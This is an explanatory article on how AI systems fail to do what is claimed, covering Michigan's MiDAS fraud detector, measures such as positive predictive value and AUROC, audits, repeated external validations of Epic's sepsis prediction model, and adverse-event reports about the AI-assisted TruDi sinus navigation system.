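# Holding AI systems to their claims: audits, incident databases and functional safety

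## What it means for an AI system not to work

Companies and public agencies sell and use many AI systems that do not do what their makers claim, or that fail at the job they were bought to do. Both are functionality failures. Most of the tools for dealing with these failures are older than AI: tests on independent data, clearance before sale, audits, advertising law, public records of incidents, crash reports and recalls, and engineering safety standards. Laws that require AI developers to report incidents are recent.

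From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used one such system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to search benefit claims for fraud and impose fines and penalties automatically. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of false accusations at more than 20,000. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had two young children and had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. A later account, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024), puts the number of people at about 40,000. An initial state review found an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017).

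### The assumption that AI works

Raji and colleagues argue that most debate about AI policy skips the question of whether a system works. They were surprised that critics, and not just vendors, seldom raise it. They cite a survey of AI ethics guidelines in which few documents mentioned that a system might not work as advertised, and only one explicitly called for AI to meet public expectations. Research on fairness often tries to balance fairness against accuracy, which presumes that the unfair model was accurate to begin with. An explanation can help a rejected applicant do better next time, but only if the model behind the rejection measures something real. They borrow Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on the hype it attacks, and they include in it the fear of losing control of AI, which they consider premature. As exceptions, they cite the US Food and Drug Administration's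 guidelines on AI in medical software and the European Union's draft AI Act, which both treated performance as something a maker has to show.

Asking first whether a product works changes the argument. People may disagree for years about whether a working product's benefits outweigh its harms, but a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh. Raji and colleagues add that performance claims are often easier to measure than claims about justice, and that consumer-protection law already covers products that do not work. The point about measurement holds best in extreme cases. When a system works for some people some of the time, experts can disagree about its error rate, as they do in one of the paper's own examples.

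Raji and colleagues consider three definitions of what it means for an AI system to work, and reject each as it stands. The first, that the system is fit for its intended use, is useful but incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. The second, that it meets the vendor's performance claims, lets the vendor choose a specification too weak for the problem. The third, that it meets the expectations of everyone with a stake in it, is too broad because it counts every ethical objection to the system as a failure, along with its malfunctions.

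A workable definition combines the two narrower ones. A system has a functionality failure if it does not do what its maker claims or what its intended use requires. The second condition covers systems that meet their vendors' modest claims but are still inadequate for their intended use. Intended use means the task, people and setting for which someone offers the system. The definition remains somewhat vague because a seller can leave the intended use unstated.

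### Four ways to fail

Lacking a precise definition, Raji and colleagues worked backwards from failures. They began with a repository of more than 800 AI controversies, crowdsourced from journalism professionals, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. They included a case if someone had claimed that the technology was AI, machine learning or data-driven, and if the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They then tagged each case with the element that failed or the cause of the failure, merged and regrouped the tags over several rounds, and picked well-known examples from the press and the academic literature to illustrate the result. The collection can show how varied the failures are but not how common, since nobody knows how many systems worked well over the same years.

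The resulting taxonomy has four parts. *Impossible tasks* are those that no system could perform, because either the idea behind the task is unsound or the necessary data do not exist. For example, in 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics replied that the only plausible link between appearance and criminality is bias in who gets labelled a criminal.

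*Engineering failures* come from faulty design, faulty implementation or missing safety features. After the BBC exposed cheating in English tests taken by international students in Britain, the Educational Testing Service, which ran the tests, used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the exam for someone else. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable". The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check the results, began cancelling visas. Experts for the two sides later disagreed about the method's error rate, with estimates ranging from 1% to 30%. If those figures are the share of "invalid" verdicts that were wrong, between about 340 and 10,000 tests were wrongly classed as invalid. Of 12,500 people who appealed their immigration decisions, 3,600 won, though only a fraction of them won by disproving the cheating allegation.

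*Post-deployment failures* appear only once a system meets conditions its designers did not foresee: a change in its surroundings, a deliberate attack, or unexpected user behavior. For example, Google's search engine, using a large language model, answered a query about what to do during a seizure with a list of things *not* to do, because the model had not handled the negation in its source.

*Communication failures* occur in what people say about a system. The start-up ScaleFactor raised money by claiming that its AI could replace accountants for small businesses. According to former employees, dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work, and some customers received books full of errors.

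A product can belong to several of these categories. They are useful because they suggest where a check was needed. Someone could have stopped the face-reading project by arguing against it before any code was written. The voice-recognition method needed testing against recordings of known speakers, whereas the error in the seizure answer might have escaped any reasonable test and been discovered only through use. In ScaleFactor's case, the sales pitch needed examining.

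### A product, a job and a setting

Official advice took up the point within two years. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), whose writing group included Raji, had a separate section on "product functionality issues" among the risks of general-purpose AI. Meanwhile the systems improved enormously. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and their successors are much stronger. It no longer makes sense to ask whether AI works in general, but a benefits office or a hospital still has to find out whether a given product does a given job in its own setting.

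The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found an example in a medical trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some had a chatbot to consult, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots' models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better, with 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming one.

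Communication failed at two points. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, users left symptoms the model needed out of their first message. And although the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, users often failed to pick it out from the wrong ones. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now well behind the best, so the 34.5% is a poor guide to current chatbots. The lesson about testing is less dated. Neither exam-style questions nor simulated patients predicted how real people would fare, so only another trial with people could show whether newer models have closed the gap.

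Running the same task repeatedly exposes a different weakness, inconsistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. They ran each task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the consistency score for the task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because users at least know what to expect. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability measure also includes robustness to rewording and the quality of a model's stated confidence.

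One part of that average did improve, as the confidence that recent models stated matched their actual success rates more closely. Recent models also broke fewer rules, but the researchers score that separately so that an average cannot hide a rare and severe violation. The study covers just two sets of tasks, each with a single software set-up. The researchers dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one set because they contained errors, which can make a working system look broken. Still, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may serve well as an assistant to someone who checks its work, but be unacceptable on its own.

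### Measuring an alarm

Many of the AI systems that cause trouble work as alarms that flag a patient, a claimant, a face or a bag. Four measures describe how well they do this.

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. *Positive predictive value* is the share of its alarms that are correct. Positive predictive value is usually what matters to the person affected by an alarm, and it depends heavily on *prevalence*, the share of true cases among everyone the system examines.

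Take an alarm with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and let it screen 10,000 people of whom 1% have the condition it looks for.

| | True cases | Non-cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The alarm sounds 1,080 times and is right 90 times, which is about 8%. In symbols, with prevalence as a fraction:

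positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

When the same alarm sounds, it is right half the time at 10% prevalence and nine times in ten at 50%. With the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 99.1% to be right half the time at 1% prevalence. A seller could truthfully call the original alarm "90% accurate" because it classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 people correctly, but a device that never sounded would be 99% accurate by that measure.

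Michigan's 93% error rate amounts to a positive predictive value of 7%, almost the figure in the example. The match is weak evidence of the cause, because a value that low can come from a good detector looking for something rare or a bad detector looking for something common. Reviewing accusations also doesn't show how much fraud the system missed. Designers also choose which errors to avoid. In the case of the English tests, Raji and colleagues could not establish that the voice-recognition method favoured sensitivity over specificity, but they saw far more effort go into finding cheats than into protecting people who had not cheated.

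Many systems produce a score, and somebody then decides how high it must be to set off an alarm. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank cases, without depending on that threshold. It is the chance that the system scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two true cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-cases score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The true case scores higher in five of the six pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83. Rabanser and colleagues apply the same calculation to an agent's confidence, measuring how often it was more confident in a task it completed than in one it failed. Because AUROC compares pairs, it does not account for prevalence, so when true cases are rare, a system with a high AUROC can still raise alarms that are nearly always false.

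### Five jobs

Holding the maker or user of an AI system to a claim takes five steps, and Michigan did badly at nearly all of them: stating a claim that can be tested, testing it before the system is used, noticing failures in use, finding their cause, and repairing the system or compensating the people it harmed.

The claim that a system "detects fraud" becomes testable when somebody states how many accusations may be wrong, among which claimants, and how anyone would know. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) sets out a procedure for agreeing limits and testing a product against them. Stakeholders agree numerical limits, and experts in the field help to draw a representative sample of cases. The testers then resample the results many times, a technique called bootstrapping, to estimate how much the score might vary by chance, and calculate an index of whether the product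 stays within the limits. A case study applied the procedure to two AI products from different companies.

Choosing the right data matters as much as calculating correctly. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that an organisation can record its operations accurately and still have no support for the claim at issue. A benefits agency might know exactly how much it had imposed in penalties, but that total would not show whether the claimants had cheated. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) trace the problem back to machine-learning papers that promise social benefits based on benchmark scores, with nobody accountable when those benefits fail to arrive.

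To notice failures, someone has to compare the system's outputs with the truth while it runs. Michigan later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions, Bridge Michigan reported, so the accused had to detect the errors themselves. Finding the cause was even harder. When claimants' lawyers began to contest the accusations, they discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations, according to Carr. An error rate can show that something is wrong, but identifying the faulty rule or record requires access to the code, the data and the logs.

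Compensation came last and took years. The state reimbursed people for lost benefits, and many spent the money on legal fees for their appeals. A lawsuit that ended in 2017 won safeguards on notice and time to respond. The State of Michigan (2022) then announced a $20 million settlement of a separate class action, which a judge approved in January 2024, almost nine years after the case began. The settlement covers about 3,000 people, who would receive an average of about $6,700 each before lawyers' fees. By then, some claimants had lost homes and cars, and some still fail credit checks.

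### Who does the checking

An audit is a structured check of a system against stated criteria, and it can serve several of these purposes. Its value depends a good deal on who conducts it. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, distinguishes first-party audits by a company's own staff, second-party audits by contractors, and third-party audits by outsiders who have no contract with the company.

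Staff have the best access and the best chance of getting a fault fixed, but they seldom publish what they find. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, and the decision made headlines in 2018 partly because such news rarely becomes public. Contractors may also see the code, but the client pays them and can control what they release. Independent outsiders can publish what they like but often have to work without the company's data. The news organisation ProPublica had no obligation to the company that sold a score used to predict reoffending, and showed in 2016 that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

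Usage of these terms varies. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reserves "third party" for ostensibly independent auditors engaged to do an audit, usually under set standards, and notes that investigations by journalists and academics are not conventionally counted as audits. A non-profit that Facebook hired to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar was a third party by that usage, but a second party under the survey's definition because Facebook was its client. The stricter definition, under which a third party has no contract with the company it audits, is safer because companies like the label. When the recruitment-software firm pymetrics advertised a "third-party audit" of its product, researchers objected in an open letter that the firm had funded the study and that its employees had co-written it.

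Auditors who have more access tend to have less independence, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a way to give them both. Outside auditors would get secure access to non-public information, verify a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. Auditors take more on trust at the lower levels, while the highest are meant to rule out deliberate deception as well as honest error. The proposal covers only companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, so it would not apply to a state agency with a fraud detector.

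## A sepsis alarm in US hospitals: validation before and after deployment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can shut down a patient's organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague, and doctors miss cases.

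In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, software meant to detect sepsis earlier. It reads each patient's record every 15 minutes and produces a score from 0 to 100. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert appears on a doctor's or nurse's screen. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on, and Dutta and colleagues think it may be the most widely used machine-learning model in health care.

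Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient to estimate a risk. Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 in documentation that only its customers can read, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Others could test this claim, but for three years few people outside the company did.

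### The test at Michigan

External validation means testing a finished model on data from places or people that its makers did not use to build it, usually by someone other than the maker. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic model. Their hospital had been running the model, so they could compare its stored scores with what happened to the patients. They examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

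The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the alarm sounded in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Most of the 843 patients received antibiotics in good time anyway, so they did not need the alarm. It might have sped up treatment for only the other 183, or one patient for every 38 stays in which it sounded.

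Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and would suit attending physicians and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have given hospitals fewer false alarms, but they would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases already being missed, and it would not have changed the AUROC. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, offered a better defence of Epic, saying that its analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and of when sepsis begins.

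### Learning from the doctors

Epic had trained version 1 on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. Billing habits vary between hospitals and between departments, so the codes are an unreliable record of who had sepsis. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model trained this way learns to predict the sepsis that doctors recognise, at the time they recognise it, because the cases they miss are labelled as patients without sepsis.

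Version 1 made this worse by using antibiotics as predictors. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, the score jumps at 12:15, and at 2 p.m. the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The model appears to have given nearly two hours' warning, but the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports how another Michigan team measured the effect in 77,000 hospitalised adults. When the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay, the model's AUROC was 0.87. It dropped to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the standard test when a doctor suspects a bloodstream infection, it was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

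*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a median warning time of zero minutes at two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. Half of the patients who had sepsis and set off the alarm did so only after the sepsis had begun. When an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. An alert appeared only when somebody opened the patient's chart, which may explain part of the delay.

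### Differences between hospitals

Version 1's performance also varied widely between hospitals. A study of nine hospitals found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with higher rates of sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. About 12% of patients developed sepsis in the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs, compared with 4% to 5% in the two with the highest. A plausible reason is that patients developing sepsis stand out less when many others on the ward are already very ill.

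Patel and colleagues combined the results from these nine hospitals with those of the two Michigan studies, covering 922,754 patients in all. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. This average deserves little weight because nine of the 11 sets of results came from one study and the other two from one hospital, and because almost none of the variation between sites was due to chance (heterogeneity was 99.7%). It is more telling that none of the 11 results reached 0.76, the bottom of the range Epic had reported.

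An alarm's performance can also change within a hospital. Sepsis alerts rose at 24 US hospitals in the first wave of COVID-19 even though the hospitals had fewer patients, and nurses at Michigan described alert levels that "felt untenable", according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Tests on patients from 2019 could not have predicted this rise, so a hospital that validates an alarm before deployment still has to monitor it afterwards.

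### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022, a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Epic trained it on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if clinicians suspected an infection, as shown by a culture and antibiotics, and the patient's organs were measurably failing. A hospital can also retrain the model on its own past patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

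Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it first (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). At each system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
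|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 0.13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 0.26 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 0.25 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 0.20 |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. Version 1, running in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values from 0.07 to 0.14. Version 2 also depended much less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), its AUROC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90.

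A hospital that copies another's alarm threshold can miss more cases than expected. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, but it would have caught fewer at Michigan, which needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. The hospital with the highest AUROC also didn't have the most reliable alarms. The model ranked patients better at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but a larger share of its alarms were false at MetroHealth because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

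The 60% figure also leaves out patients the model could not score reliably. In a patient's first hour, version 2 gives unreliable scores until a complete blood count comes back. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded those scores, which excluded any patient who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%.

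Wong and colleagues tested the alarm while it was live, which created a problem they could not fully solve. An alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert could help cause the patient to be counted as having it. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch to version 2, which suggests that the effect was small. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions without showing anyone the scores, but the hospitals already depended on the alarm for patient care.

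### Counting patients or counting alerts

The figures in the table count each encounter once, based on whether any score crossed the threshold before sepsis began. Evaluators can also judge each score separately, based on whether sepsis followed within a fixed number of hours. The two methods can give very different results for the same alarm.

A patient's score might cross the threshold at 8 a.m. on Monday and stay above it until sepsis begins at 8 p.m. on Wednesday. Counted by encounter, the model has one success. But it has produced about 240 scores in those 60 hours, and if a score is correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, about 16 were right and 224 were wrong.

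Scored this way, with a four-hour limit, version 2 had a positive predictive value of 2% to 4% across Wong's four health systems. Staff would have had to deal with 24 to 69 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. The number fell to 21 to 35 with a 12-hour limit, and to 4 to 8 if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. Sensitivity at four hours fell to between 25% and 44%. At Oregon, a quarter of the alarms counted as correct by encounter came more than 81 hours before sepsis, which is early enough to put a patient on a watch list but little help in deciding when to start treatment.

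*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared per-patient with per-prediction evaluation on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. The AUROC fell from 0.86 per patient to 0.62 per prediction, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24.

They argue that the per-patient method makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores false alarms earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The median stay for patients with sepsis was nearly seven days. The method can also make the model look worse, because a patient who spends a week in hospital without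 sepsis has hundreds of chances to set off a false alarm. But with so many short stays, it probably favours the model overall.

Wong's per-prediction AUROCs at four hours were higher, from 0.75 to 0.86. Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's supplied version without local retraining and calculated performance separately for each hour of the stay. Either choice could account for the difference.

An obvious way to reduce the number of alerts is to mute the alarm for eight hours after it sounds. Wong and colleagues recommend this, although they point out that it cannot make the alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated it, the AUROC fell to 0.53, perhaps because an early false alarm silenced a later correct one. A hospital considering muting therefore needs to test the alarm with muting on, as staff will experience it.

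The right count for a hospital depends on how it uses the alarm. If a nurse reviews each flagged patient once and adds some of them to a watch list, the per-patient figures are roughly right. If a warning interrupts a doctor every time the score is high, the per-prediction figures are closer to what that doctor experiences.

### A silent test with three definitions

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested version 2 before deciding whether to use it. The group first trained the model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters from 2023. In a silent evaluation lasting more than five months in 2024, the model then scored every adult patient, and the software stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. Because the alarm could not influence treatment, the test avoided the problem that Wong and colleagues had faced.

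Dutta and colleagues then compared the scores from 198,494 encounters with three official definitions of sepsis. The last two columns of the table use a threshold that balances sensitivity against specificity.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research; training this model | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
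| SEP-1 | Medicare's reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

None of these definitions is the single correct one. They serve different purposes, and doctors disagree about who has sepsis even when they have the whole record. But a vendor could truthfully quote 0.94 and a critic 0.85 from the same scores. A claim about a sepsis alarm is therefore testable only if it specifies the definition of sepsis used. A hospital that buys the alarm to improve its Medicare quality figures should care most about SEP-1.

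The mix of patients also raised the headline figures. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and most of those patients were easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The model did best in the emergency department and worst in intensive care, where nearly everyone is at high risk.

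Dutta and colleagues also checked whether version 2 shared the fault that had undermined version 1, its reliance on clinicians' suspicions. Removing scores from after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made little or no difference under any definition of sepsis, and they conclude that performance did not fall significantly before doctors recognised sepsis. But under the Sepsis-3 definition, removing scores from after the first lactate test cut the AUROC to 0.75. Version 2 relies on clinicians' suspicions far less than version 1 did, but perhaps more than their conclusion suggests.

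At the balanced threshold for Sepsis-3, the alarm would have sounded in 21% of encounters. Raising the threshold reduced false alarms, but no setting raised the positive predictive value above 50%. Epic's own tests had put that value between 14% and 20% at 60% sensitivity, and Dutta and colleagues found 20%. This time the company's figures agreed with the results at an outside hospital. Dutta and colleagues think this may be because the hospital had trained the model on its own patients.

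A silent test cannot show whether an alarm helps patients, because nobody acts on its alerts. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that linked the Epic model to better outcomes, with 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alert. That study compared periods before and after the introduction and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alert led doctors to record more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if the alert saved no lives. Wong's study was not designed to measure deaths, so the case for version 2 depends on how well it predicts sepsis.

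### Version 1 after version 2

The product improved after outside criticism. Version 2 dealt with problems the critics had raised, and independent tests confirmed the improvement, but the timing does not prove that the critics caused the redesign.

Many hospitals did not benefit from version 2. In May 2025 Epic reported that 125 organisations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. By August version 2 had reached 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Houston's county hospitals had switched on version 1 in December 2022, a month after Epic released version 2. Publishing a bad result can persuade a vendor to improve its product, but nobody recalled version 1, so each customer still had to decide whether to upgrade.

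Retraining may be one obstacle, especially for small hospitals. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta's study had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months. At that rate, a hospital of their average size would need nearly three years to collect the 35,000 encounters that Epic recommends.

### Who had to test it

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run Epic's models silently before using them, and to budget for continued monitoring and local validation, which means testing a model on the hospital's own patients. Hospitals followed this advice unevenly.

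*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reports that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in a 2024 survey had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy. It also reports that 71% had evaluated all or most of them, and 79% had monitored models after introducing them. Only about half of the hospitals approached replied, and those that do more checking may have been more likely to respond. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that, in 2023 data, 61% of hospitals using such models had tested accuracy on data from their own organisation. This narrower measure is more useful for the sepsis alarm because its performance varies so much between hospitals.

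One way federal regulators could get involved was through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before sale. Some software counts as a device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its advice. Such a review is hard when the software produces a proprietary score that calls for action within hours, and FDA guidance from 2022 listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. The agency issued more permissive guidance in January 2026. It has authorised at least one sepsis prediction tool from another developer, but all the performance figures above for Epic's model came from the company or from hospital researchers, not from an FDA review.

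The other route was disclosure, through ONC's conditions for certifying the record software that hospitals rely on to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, the HTI-1 rule required certified software that offered a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about it. These included who built and funded the tool, its intended use, its training data, its performance and how the developer would maintain it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), which gives a sepsis alert as an example. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

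These "model cards" could have helped a hospital ask the right questions about version 1, such as how Epic had decided which patients had sepsis. They would not have shown that the model did worse elsewhere unless somebody had tested it there. An AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 would have been an accurate entry, because Epic had found that range in its own tests.

ONC has now withdrawn the model card requirement. In December 2025 it proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and drop the model cards. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 criteria, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. But it still drops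 the model cards, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

The lack of evidence that the cards are useful is a weak argument for dropping them, since they had been compulsory for less than a year when ONC proposed to do so. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027. From then on, a hospital that wants to know how a vendor tested its alarm will have to rely on what the vendor agrees to disclose, or test the alarm itself.

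## A surgical navigation device with added AI: clearance, adverse-event reports and recall

The TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons guide instruments through a patient's sinuses, had FDA clearance, unlike the sepsis model that hospitals bought from Epic. TruDi's makers must report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but nobody has established whether the AI features added to the system in 2021 have harmed patients.

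Sinus surgeons work close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain with blood. TruDi shows them where the tip of an instrument is. A pad near the patient generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the system calculates the tip's position from that current. A tracker on the patient's forehead compensates for head movements. Staff use a probe to match the patient's face to a CT or MR scan, and the tip then appears as an icon on the scan.

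Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, launched TruDi in 2018 and added two AI features in September 2021. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the CT scan, so the system can warn the surgeon when an instrument approaches one. TruPath calculates the shortest route that reaches a target without crossing bone. Acclarent (2021) promised "reliable and efficient" planning and navigation but gave no error rate for either feature. It also warned that inaccurate navigation could injure the eye sockets or the central nervous system.

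### Reports and lawsuits

The FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in TruDi's first three years on the market. Since Acclarent added AI, the agency has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026. The reports describe at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after injuries to a major artery.

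Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool" and that the company set "as a goal only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these allegations. Even if the 80% figure is right, it means little unless we know what it measured, because mislabelling a small air pocket is much less dangerous than mislabelling an artery.

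Acclarent denies the allegations and says that it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI had caused any injury.

### Clearance by comparison

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and TruDi is in the middle one, Class II. Most new Class II devices that need FDA review reach the market through a 510(k), an application named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The applicant has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe and effective.

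To be substantially equivalent, a device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If its technology differs, the applicant must also show that the device is at least as safe and effective and raises no new questions about safety or effectiveness. According to an archived FDA page, the agency usually decides within 90 days and does not inspect the factory first.

Version 2 of TruDi received clearance in January 2020. Its predicates were an earlier Acclarent navigation system and one from another company, Fiagon. The application included bench and cadaver tests but no clinical data, according to the summary republished by Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software. Version 3 followed in July 2023, with version 2 as its predicate.

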